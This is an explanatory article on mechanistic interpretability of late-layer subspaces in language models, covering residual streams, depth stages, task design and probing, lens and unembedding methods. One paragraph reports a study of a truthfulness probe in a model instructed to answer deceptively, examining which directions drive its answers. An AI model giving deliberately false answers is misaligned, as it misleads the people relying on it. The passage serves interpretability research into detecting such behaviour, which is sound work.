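# Reasoning, validation and answer production in the late-layer subspaces of language models

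## What it means for late-layer subspaces to have separate jobs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers with the same design. The numbers that pass between the layers are called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the activations contain and how the network computes with them. One of the field's newer questions concerns the late layers, roughly the last half of the stack. Researchers have reported subspaces there, small portions of the activations that each appear to do one job without affecting related ones. One subspace might carry the result of an inference, another a verdict on whether a proposed answer is right, and another the choice of the word to output. Most of this work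 dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses fairly small open models.

### One token's path through a transformer

Suppose a prompt contains a short argument and asks the model to answer 1 if the argument is valid and 2 if it is invalid. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. In Qwen3-8B, one of two models examined in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 36 layers. The vector at the last token of the prompt matters most because the model computes its answer from it.

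Each layer makes two additions to the vector. The attention step gathers information from this position and earlier ones, mixes it and adds the mixture. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) step then takes the vector at this one position, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps like this, leaving out some rescaling:

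$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, which equals the embedding plus everything the first $\ell$ layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this running total as the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

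The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector (the sum of the products of matching entries). In the prompt about the argument, whether "2" scores higher than "1" therefore depends on a single number, the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector (the row for "2" minus the row for "1").

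### Directions, subspaces and projection

For a three-dimensional example, let $h = (5, 5, 2)$ be an activation and $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ a direction, meaning a vector of length 1. The amount of $h$ along $u$ is their dot product, $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is $7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$. The remainder, $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$, has a dot product of 0 with $u$.

A second direction, $v = (0, 0, 1)$, is at right angles to $u$. All the combinations of $u$ and $v$ form a plane, which is a subspace of rank 2, the rank being the number of independent directions. Because $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, they are an orthonormal basis of the plane. The projection of $h$ onto the plane is $7u + 2v = (4.2, 5.6, 2)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. With the basis vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection is $UU^\top h$ and the remainder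 is $(I - UU^\top)h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formulas are the same in Qwen3-8B, but a rank-2 subspace there leaves 4,094 dimensions outside it instead of one.

Interpreting a direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the amount of the activation along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence that not all do. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, which seems right.

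If $u$ and $v$ are turned together by any angle within their plane, they still span the same plane and give the same projection. So evidence that a subspace matters for some behaviour does not establish what its individual axes mean, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Perpendicular subspaces can also interfere with one another, because the model divides the residual stream vector by roughly its length before most components read it, a step the equations above leave out. If the last entry of $h$ grows from 2 to 7, the amount along $u$ is still 7, but after the division it drops from 0.95 to 0.70. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) worked out the consequences of this interference in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. In models they trained to do addition, the effect was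 small: artificially changing the lengths by up to about 10% made attention switch to a different token about 1% of the time.

### Layers, heads and neurons

A subspace is distinct from the parts of the network that read and write it. A layer is a step in the computation, and many subspaces coexist at the same layer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, located the neurons that mattered most for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, but they were largely different neurons, with an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% across domains. A separation can also run through the whole depth of a model. *Neural networks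 are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports subspaces for syntax and for meaning that stayed selective at every layer of small models. The result for meaning is less surprising, because the paraphrases in the test often shared words.

Attention heads work in parallel inside an attention step. Elhage and colleagues note that each head reads from and writes to comparatively small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The head does the computation, and the subspace it writes to holds the output for later layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found low-rank subspaces that act as channels between layers, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. An earlier component influences a later one to the extent that the subspace it writes to lines up with the subspace the later one reads from, which is the principle behind *The Communication Map of a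 Transformer* (2026).

A neuron is a single coordinate inside an MLP. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which sets those axes apart from other directions. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the outputs unchanged. We therefore have little reason to expect a job to line up with one coordinate of the stream. Even inside the MLP, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

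### Two senses of "nearby"

Two late-layer subspaces found a few layers apart may or may not hold the same information. Suppose one analysis finds a subspace after layer 22 of 36 and another finds one after layer 24. The residual stream carries its contents forward, so both analyses may have found the same information. Or layers 23 and 24 may have read the first subspace and written something new, such as the digit to output.

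They can also lie close in angle. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so values far from zero need an explanation. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) computed one direction for whether a model labels an argument valid and another for whether it labels a statement true. The cosine between the two, averaged over layers, was 0.53 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The cosine between validity and harmlessness, a control concept, was −0.12 to −0.17.

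At a cosine of 0.6, removing everything along the validity direction also removes 36% of the squared length of the plausibility direction, so deleting one damages the other. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that adding the plausibility vector changed the models' validity judgements, and adding the validity vector changed their plausibility judgements. The errors the models make without any added vector fit the same pattern. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it correctly judged 100% of valid arguments whose conclusions were true in the real world, but 61% of those whose conclusions were false (such as "Some dogs are cats", from premises that entail it).

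### Three jobs, one output token

One of Kean and Boix-Adsera's test items has two premises: the desk is pink, and if the desk is cool, then it is pink. The proposed conclusion is that the desk is cool. The right answer is 2, invalid, because the desk could be pink for some other reason.

The model has to do three jobs to get from this prompt to that digit. Reasoning is computing a result that is not in the prompt. Here the model has to match the fact against the rule, identify that the fact affirms the "then" part and not the "if" part, and conclude that the desk may or may not be cool. Validation is judging whether a given answer, step or argument is correct. In this case the offered conclusion does not follow from the premises, so the argument is invalid. Answer production is turning the result, "invalid", into the token "2".

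Changing the prompt separates the jobs, at least partly. If the premises were that the desk is cool and that cool desks are pink, and the question were what colour the desk is, the model would have to reason but would have no offered conclusion to check. If the instructions asked for A or B instead of 1 or 2, the logic would stay the same and only answer production would change. Reasoning and validation are harder to distinguish in the original task, because "invalid" is both something the prompt does not state and a verdict on something it does. A subspace that carries "invalid" therefore fits both definitions, and this task alone cannot show whether to call it a reasoning or a validation subspace.

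All three jobs also affect the same output, so damage to any of them can produce a wrong digit, or accuracy near 50% if the model ends up guessing. At the last layer they examined in Qwen3-8B, Kean and Boix-Adsera removed a subspace they had found by training on logic problems. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions with 1/2 answers fell to 0%, but accuracy on the same questions with A/B answers did not suffer. At that depth, the subspace evidently carried the choice of digit.

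Validation can also be separated from answer production. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* by keeping the item under judgement fixed and changing only the instruction. They fitted a simple linear readout on activations from the question of whether a proposed answer is correct. It scored 0.815 AUROC, the probability that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing. When the question became whether the answer is *incorrect*, the same readout fell to 0.650. Removing from the readout the few directions that shift with the instruction brought it back to 0.802, so the judgement was still readable even though the model had to express it differently.

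### Three grades of claim

"This subspace does logic" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports.

The weakest claim is that the subspace contains information about validity. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones using the subspace alone. This shows that some direction in the subspace predicts the label, but many other directions might predict it equally well, and the model may use none of them.

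A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. Researchers can support it by changing what the subspace carries, running the remaining layers, and observing a change in the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, they compared the directions that the probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's answer. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing directions that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was narrower, 12.2%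 against 8.5%, when they chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other. This was only one probe in one model, but its high accuracy was clearly not enough to identify what drove the answer.

The strongest of the three claims is that the subspace serves this job and not others. Suppose that swapping the subspace's contents turns the 2 into a 1. The subspace might carry the logic, or it might carry the digit. Showing that it carries the logic requires showing that the same intervention doesn't impair tasks with the same format and answer tokens but no logic. Showing that two subspaces have separate jobs requires intervening on each and finding that it impairs its own task but not the other. Han and colleagues' results illustrate selectivity, though for neurons rather than subspaces. Replacing the activations of one task's most important neurons cut accuracy on other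 tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%.

Joshi and colleagues stress that finding one set of components that changes a behaviour when altered does not rule out other sets that would do the same. Evidence that a subspace is selective for logic therefore does not show that it is the only such subspace.

### Rival pictures of the late layers

Kean and Boix-Adsera describe three broad ways a model's capacities might be organised, and note that these are not wholly exclusive. In the specialised picture, each job has its own compact subspace, and removing it should harm that job and little else. In the shared-workspace picture, many tasks pass their intermediate results through one common set of directions, so removing those directions should harm many kinds of flexible reasoning together. In the third picture, distributed mixed codes, information about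 many variables is blended across many dimensions, and no small subspace belongs to any one job. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex similarly respond to combinations of variables, a property called "mixed selectivity" that *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reviews.

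## Choosing the layers, token positions and tasks

Deciding between these pictures takes experiments on particular subspaces, and each experiment requires choosing a layer, token position and task. A 36-layer model reading a 60-token prompt produces 2,160 residual-stream vectors, too many to search one by one. Kean and Boix-Adsera sampled 15 depths in each of their two models. These choices also affect the conclusion. An experiment on only the last two layers is likely to find subspaces that carry output tokens. Reasoning is also hard to tell from validation when the only task is judging arguments.

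### The four-stage account of depth

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, an early study of what happens at each depth, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy. Interfering with the first layer severely damaged performance in every model, and the final layers were also sensitive, but changes to the middle layers had surprisingly little effect.

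They combined these results with other measurements, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages. In "detokenization", early attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens and join up the pieces of words and names. In "feature engineering", the model builds up meanings. Linear probes for whether a word has the same sense in two sentences work best in the middle layers. "Prediction ensembling" starts around the midpoint, where neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and their density peaks at about 85% of depth. "Residual sharpening" occupies roughly the last tenth of the layers, where neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the MLP steps make larger additions.

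Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can host several stages, and that individual tokens may depart from the average. They also derived the scheme mainly from random stretches of ordinary text. The scheme is a reason to look for answer production near the end of the model, but it has no stage for checking an answer and doesn't locate multi-step inference.

### The three-phase account

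Lad and colleagues tracked predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate vector. This works poorly until late in the model, because earlier vectors don't yet express their contents in the directions that the unembedding reads. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, instead trained a correction for each layer:

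$$\tilde h_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell$$

They chose the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that applying the unembedding to $\tilde h_\ell$ gives nearly the same token probabilities as the model's real output. They then took the subspace spanned by the input directions that $A_\ell$ alters most, and measured the similarity between each layer's subspace and the next layer's as the average cosine of the angles between them. In the eight models they studied (Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, 1 to 32 billion parameters), this similarity rises, levels off and then falls across the layers, and the two bends in the curve separate three phases.

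| | Candidates seeded | Candidates narrowed | Winner written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| How often the logit lens ranks the final token first | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |
| Layers gained per 10 added to a Qwen2.5 model | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Layers gained per 10 added to an OLMo2 model | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

During seeding, the activations spread into more dimensions, and the trained lens already ranks the eventual token first at roughly 20–35% of positions. During narrowing, the number of dimensions stays fairly steady while that share rises to about 56%. During writing, the layers' additions grow up to tenfold, concentrate on fewer directions and align the winning token's representation with the unembedding.

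If the writing phase takes six layers regardless of model size, it fills 21% of a 28-layer model but only 9% of a 64-layer one. A percentage of depth that works in a small model may therefore select layers from the wrong phase in a large one.

The phases are better as a guide to where to search than as an account of mechanism. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions, and they say that their interpretation rests on correlations. Their procedure also looks for one bend in each half of the curve, so it would report three phases for a curve of almost any shape. The better evidence is that single-peaked curves fit the data well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for most models and 0.75 at worst. And narrowing down the next word of a web page may have little to do with working out whether an argument is valid. (The Jacobian lens, which a later section explains, gives yet another way to divide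 a model into bands of layers.)

Averages can also mislead about a particular token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a method that picks, for each token, the layer most relevant to predicting the next one. For a category of features covering syntax, single tokens and noise, the method picked the deepest third of the layers it compared 40.1% of the time and the shallowest third 25.5%, although syntactic and single-token features are usually thought to belong in shallow layers. This is a reason to measure depth on the prompts being studied. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) provides a simple measure, a token's settling layer, which is the earliest layer from which the logit lens's top prediction matches the final one and stays there. Layers before and after the settling layer are natural ones to compare.

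### Likelihood scoring and generation

Another way to choose layers is to remove them and measure the effect on performance, but the result depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Only the first few layers seemed to matter under likelihood scoring, which counts the offered answer that the model gives the highest probability as its choice. But removing middle and deep layers caused substantial drops in performance on the same questions when the model had to write out its response.

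Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, give a likely reason, although they removed individual weights, not layers. They took questions that Qwen3-8B could answer both by generating the answer and by picking it from a list of options, then deleted half the model's weights. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the damaged model could no longer generate the answer but still picked it from the options. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. A model that always writes its top choice won't produce a token ranked third, but that token can easily rank above three wrong options. Across all languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its top choice, while the chance of finding the right answer in ten random samples barely changed (57.0% to 56.3%).

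So likelihood scoring can miss damage to answer production almost entirely. Comparing it with generation helps, because if removing part of a model lowers only the generation score, the reasoning may well be intact. But a model also has many more chances to make a mistake when generating, so a drop in that score doesn't show which job failed. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, reduced this problem by giving Llama-3.1-8B 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so at least part of the damage was to the arithmetic, or to producing its result, rather than to the writing of long solutions.

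### Removing layers from models that do mathematics

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found that it mostly doesn't change which layers are important. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, and one trained by reinforcement learning. They disabled one layer at a time and gave the models two sets of mathematics problems.

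Layer 23 of 28 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama were critical both before and after post-training. At least in these two families, it is therefore reasonable to start with a base model's critical layers when studying models trained from it. Disabling a critical layer cut accuracy by 60–80%, although Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10–30%.

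It is less clear whether these are reasoning layers. Mathematics solutions are much longer than trivia answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. Shrestha and colleagues also found that removing layer 23 from the instruction-tuned Qwen model sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in its code, so the layer evidently matters for more than mathematics.

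Removing a layer is also different from removing a subspace. Disabling layer 23 removes what that layer adds, whereas ablating a subspace just after it removes what the embedding and every layer through 23 have written to that subspace. A critical layer therefore suggests where to start, probably at its output rather than its input.

Other methods put reasoning at other depths. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models patterns such as ABBA in two vocabularies with no words in common ("cat dog dog cat", "oil pig pig oil"). A probe trained to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary transferred best to the other in the middle layers, where individual words were harder to identify. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) assign reasoning to layers 17–27 of 28 in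 Qwen2.5-7B, but they used only 60 prompts, and their list of layers that consistently favoured reasoning contains only 1, 2 and 18. Because these findings disagree, sweeping the second half of the model, with some middle layers for comparison, is safer than picking one depth from the literature.

### Leaving out the last layers

Some researchers exclude a model's final layers in advance. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) measures how much models attend to random vectors added to a prompt while they solve mathematics problems. It omits the last two layers and the boxed final answer because it treats both as part of forming the output. The exclusion is reasonable for that analysis, and the main trend also appears without it. In a study of the division of labour between reasoning, validation and answer production, the same exclusion would assume part of what the study is meant to find out.

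Two may also be the wrong number of layers to drop. If writing the winning token takes the last fifth of the depth, it occupies about six layers of a 28-layer model, so dropping two leaves four of them in the analysis. On the other hand, some reasoning may continue to the final layer, and dropping even two layers could remove part of it, including at the boxed answer, where a result turns into a token.

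Song and colleagues disabled what they call reasoning heads, a set of attention heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the last of its 36 layers (numbered from 0). Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by about 60 percentage points. But every token the model writes passes through that layer, so disabling heads that help to select output tokens could have the same effect. A better test would disable the same heads on a task with equally long answers but no reasoning. A study that skipped the last layer would miss both the heads and the uncertainty about what they do. Kean and Boix-Adsera included the last layers, so they could see that the late subspace in Qwen3-8B carried the choice of digit.

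### Which token to examine

A model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, so researchers studying one-token answers usually choose the last token of the prompt. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained their subspaces to preserve the model's predictions at that position, but they applied the projection at every position. A subspace they found could therefore affect the answer partly through earlier positions, such as the end of a premise. It helps to report separately where one intervened and where one measured the effect.

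In late layers, the activation at the last prompt token also encodes the response format, including which labels are permitted. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) copied the activation at this position from a sentiment question (answer "positive" or "negative") into an MMLU question (answer A, B, C or D), at the same layer of Pythia-6.9B. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but after a transition that usually falls within the first half of the model, it answered "positive" or "negative".

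In a written calculation such as 7 + 5 = 12, the model has to produce the 12 at the equals sign, so reasoning and answer production overlap there. At the 12 itself, the number is part of the input and the model can check it. A search for validation should therefore start at the result or just after it, and a search for answer production should start one token before the result. If the answer has several tokens, averaging over them is risky. Gupta and colleagues found that in factual questions, the first token of the answer took the most layers to emerge, while later tokens emerged after far fewer layers.

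The break between two written steps is another candidate, since the model has finished one step there and not begun the next. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports an experiment in a 42-layer model that took activations at the paragraph-break token from two texts, combined the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other, and examined the paragraph the model then wrote. Layers up to 25 had little influence on the paragraph's content. Most of the influence came from layers 60–80% of the way through the model, with a separate jump at the output layer that the researchers attribute to the choice of the first word. The experiment concerns plans for a paragraph, so it is only indirect evidence about steps of reasoning.

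Interventions can also be limited to some of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt, then measured the effect on the tokens it generated. In a separate test, they removed a layer's contribution only at the generated tokens. Comparing the two helps show whether the model did the relevant computation while processing the prompt or while generating the output.

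### A task design with eight conditions

The task determines which jobs an experiment can separate. Consider this prompt: "The desk is cool. The lamp is warm. Cool things are pink. Warm things are green. Proposed answer: the desk is pink." The model has to say whether the proposed answer is correct. Three changes, each with two options, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions:

| The prompt's facts | Proposed colour of the desk | Right output, 1/2 labels | Right output, A/B labels |
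|---|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool, the lamp is warm | Pink | 1 | A |
| The desk is cool, the lamp is warm | Green | 2 | B |
| The desk is pink, the lamp is green | Pink | 1 | A |
| The desk is pink, the lamp is green | Green | 2 | B |

In the top two rows, the model has to infer the colour. In the bottom two, the prompt states it, so the rules about cool and warm things are irrelevant. Pink and green occur equally often in the facts and rules of each prompt, so counting those words doesn't reveal the answer.

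The test for reasoning compares the top and bottom halves, with the proposed answer and labels held fixed. Removing a reasoning subspace should lower accuracy in the top half but not in the bottom half. General damage could produce the same pattern, because the prompts that need an inference are also harder, and general damage tends to lower accuracy on harder tasks first. It helps to use items that the intact model almost always gets right and to remove random subspaces of the same rank for comparison. Where starting accuracy still differs, Kean and Boix-Adsera's measure is useful. It divides accuracy above chance after the intervention by accuracy above chance before it.

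The prompt must not state the result that the model is meant to infer. In one of their reasoning prompts, Fartale and colleagues state that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then ask which continent Paris is in. The model could answer by copying "Europe" from the prompt.

For validation, the relevant comparison is between correct and incorrect proposals, but this also changes the output token. Suppose the contributions simply add up. Let $v$ be the difference that the verdict makes to the activation, and let $t_1$, $t_2$, $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the contributions of the four labels. Subtracting the average activation for incorrect proposals from that for correct ones gives, under each set of labels,

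$$d_{12} = v + (t_1 - t_2), \qquad d_{AB} = v + (t_A - t_B).$$

Subtracting $d_{AB}$ from $d_{12}$ cancels the verdict and leaves only the label differences, which is what a search for answer production needs. Averaging the two does not isolate the verdict, because half of each label difference remains. Both 1 and A are also the first option, and Gupta and colleagues saw Pythia-6.9B lean towards A in its middle layers. Reversing the instructions in half the prompts, so that 1 means incorrect, fixes this. The difference in those prompts is $v - (t_1 - t_2)$, and averaging it with $d_{12}$ leaves $v$. Real activations won't add up this exactly, so a direction found this way still needs a causal test.

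Every condition includes a proposal to check, so removing a validation subspace should lower accuracy in all eight. Showing that the subspace is specific to validation also requires prompts that ask for the desk's colour directly (1 for pink, 2 for green), where accuracy should not drop.

The test for answer production compares the 1/2 and A/B versions of the same prompt. Removing a subspace that carries the choice of digit should reduce accuracy on the 1/2 version but not on the A/B version. The two versions should be equally easy for the intact model. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's test of this kind, the intact models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between formats.

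A full experiment would repeat the eight conditions with many objects, properties and wordings. Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic items combine 48 sets of contents, 14 templates, two vocabularies and eight argument forms. Valid and invalid arguments contain negated rules equally often, so a negated rule doesn't predict the verdict. Other shortcuts can still occur. In an early version of one of their control tasks, a multi-step deduction test, every question whose answer was "false" named a category missing from the premises. Answering "true" whenever the premises contained the named category scored 800 out of 800. Qwen3-8B got 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one.

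An experiment that drops any of the three factors can't distinguish between two explanations. With only 1/2 labels, removing the verdict and removing the choice of digit both harm every condition. Reversing the instructions separates the two when reading activations, but not when ablating them. If every proposal is correct, a model can score perfectly by always giving the same label, and there are no incorrect proposals to compare against when looking for a verdict. If every prompt requires an inference, a subspace whose removal ruins performance might carry either the inferred colour or the judgement that the proposal matches it.

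## Finding candidate subspaces by reading activations and weights

Once the layers, token positions and prompts are chosen, the methods in this section can find candidate subspaces. They do this without changing anything inside the model, so an intervention is still needed to show whether the model uses a candidate and for which job.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Activations | Directions in order of variance |
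| Linear probe | Activations, each with a label | One or a few directions that predict the label |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | An activation and the unembedding (plus a trained correction for the tuned lens) | A score for every token |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) of the unembedding | Weights only | Directions in order of how strongly the unembedding reads them |
| Independence-based partition | Activations | A division of the whole residual stream into blocks |

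### Principal component analysis

PCA starts with $n$ activations from one layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and finds the direction $u$ of length 1 along which they vary most, meaning the one that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u^\top(h_i-\mu)\big)^2.$$

Each component after the first is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first $k$ components span the $k$-dimensional subspace that reconstructs the activations with the least squared error.

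This calculation doesn't use the model's output, and the directions that vary most can be a poor guide to the ones that matter. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3, but keeping only those two ruins the model's predictions. In Mistral, the 128 leading components at block 15 overlapped only 4% with the 128 directions most correlated with the output of block 31.

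PCA also mixes everything that differs between the prompts. In the eight-condition design, the leading components could reflect the choice between 1/2 and A/B labels rather than the verdict. One remedy is to apply PCA to the differences in activations between matched prompts. If two prompts differ only in whether the proposed colour is pink or green, the components can only reflect consequences of that change, which still include the colour word, the verdict and the output label.

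### Linear probes

Training a probe requires a label for each activation $h$, such as whether the proposed answer is correct. The probe estimates the probability of the label as $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels, and the vector $w$ is the candidate direction.

This direction best predicts the label, but the model may encode the label along a different one. Suppose one coordinate holds the verdict plus unrelated noise and a second holds only that noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the verdict exactly, so the probe gives them weights of 1 and −1, even though the second coordinate contains no information about the verdict on its own. The average activation for correct proposals minus the average for incorrect ones would point along the first coordinate only.

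A probe's accuracy can also overstate what the model has computed. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any labels on up to 4,097 training examples. Accuracy on new examples is more informative, but the probe may still have learned the task from information about the prompt, even if the model never computed the answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews the standard response, a control task with the same inputs but random labels. The difference between accuracy on the real and control tasks is called selectivity. The paper also recommends comparing the probe with the best classifier that uses only surface features of the text.

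*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks its probes against several controls in five models: shuffled labels, a classifier given only the words, and a probe on a random 64-dimensional projection of the activations. For one dataset, it also tests each probe on a type of scenario left out of training. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance in DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, and the real probes generally beat those on the random projection. If a probe on a random projection does as well as one on the full activations, the information is too widespread for a probe's success to show where it is.

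Another useful control is the same model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing and several other methods can produce plausible findings even in untrained networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which, under standard statistics, a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model may encode it nonlinearly or at another position.

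### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The final residual-stream vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero and computes $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and Norm is the model's final rescaling. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the additions are often far from zero on average. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For comparison, the same measure is 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one.

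Their tuned lens computes $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, using the same kind of trained correction as Lombardo and colleagues' three-phase analysis. It is trained to match the model's own final probabilities rather than the correct answers, which makes the lens less likely to learn the task itself. The tuned lens sharply reduced the bias.

Both lenses return token scores, so finding a subspace takes another step. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the unembedding rows for "1" and "2", the direction that favours "2" over "1" is, apart from the rescaling, $w_2 - w_1$ under the logit lens and $A_\ell^\top(w_2 - w_1)$ under the tuned lens. Either direction is a natural candidate for answer production. Belrose and colleagues also searched for the directions with the greatest influence on the tuned lens's output. Removing these directions from the model itself tended to have disproportionately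 large effects on its predictions.

For reasoning and validation the lenses are less useful, because they show which token the model is likely to produce and not what it is computing. Barez and colleagues warn that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps by anticipating the final output, and cite evidence that it skips them more than the logit lens does. The two can also give opposite pictures of the same layer. Gupta and colleagues found that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top guesses in early layers, while tokens outside the thousand most common dominate the logit lens's. (The Jacobian lens, covered in a later section, estimates effects on later tokens as well as the next one.)

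The lenses can also miss an answer that the model is able to produce. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed the average change in activation caused by adding worked examples to a prompt, then added that vector to prompts without examples. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this produced right answers more than 10% of the time, although the logit lens almost never ranked the answer in its top ten at any layer. A simplified tuned lens closed the gap between steering and decoding in only 1 of the 14 cases on which Nadaf tested it. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a steered answer usually counted as right if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next one.

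### Decomposing the unembedding

SVD rewrites the unembedding as a sum,

$$W_U = \sigma_1 a_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2 v_2^\top + \cdots,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each $a_i$ is a pattern of changes to the token scores, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest, with none below zero. Moving the final vector one unit along $v_i$ changes the scores by $\sigma_i a_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the unembedding reads that direction. No prompts are needed. The drawback is that the result contains nothing about what the model puts in each direction, and applying it to earlier layers assumes that they already use the directions of the last one.

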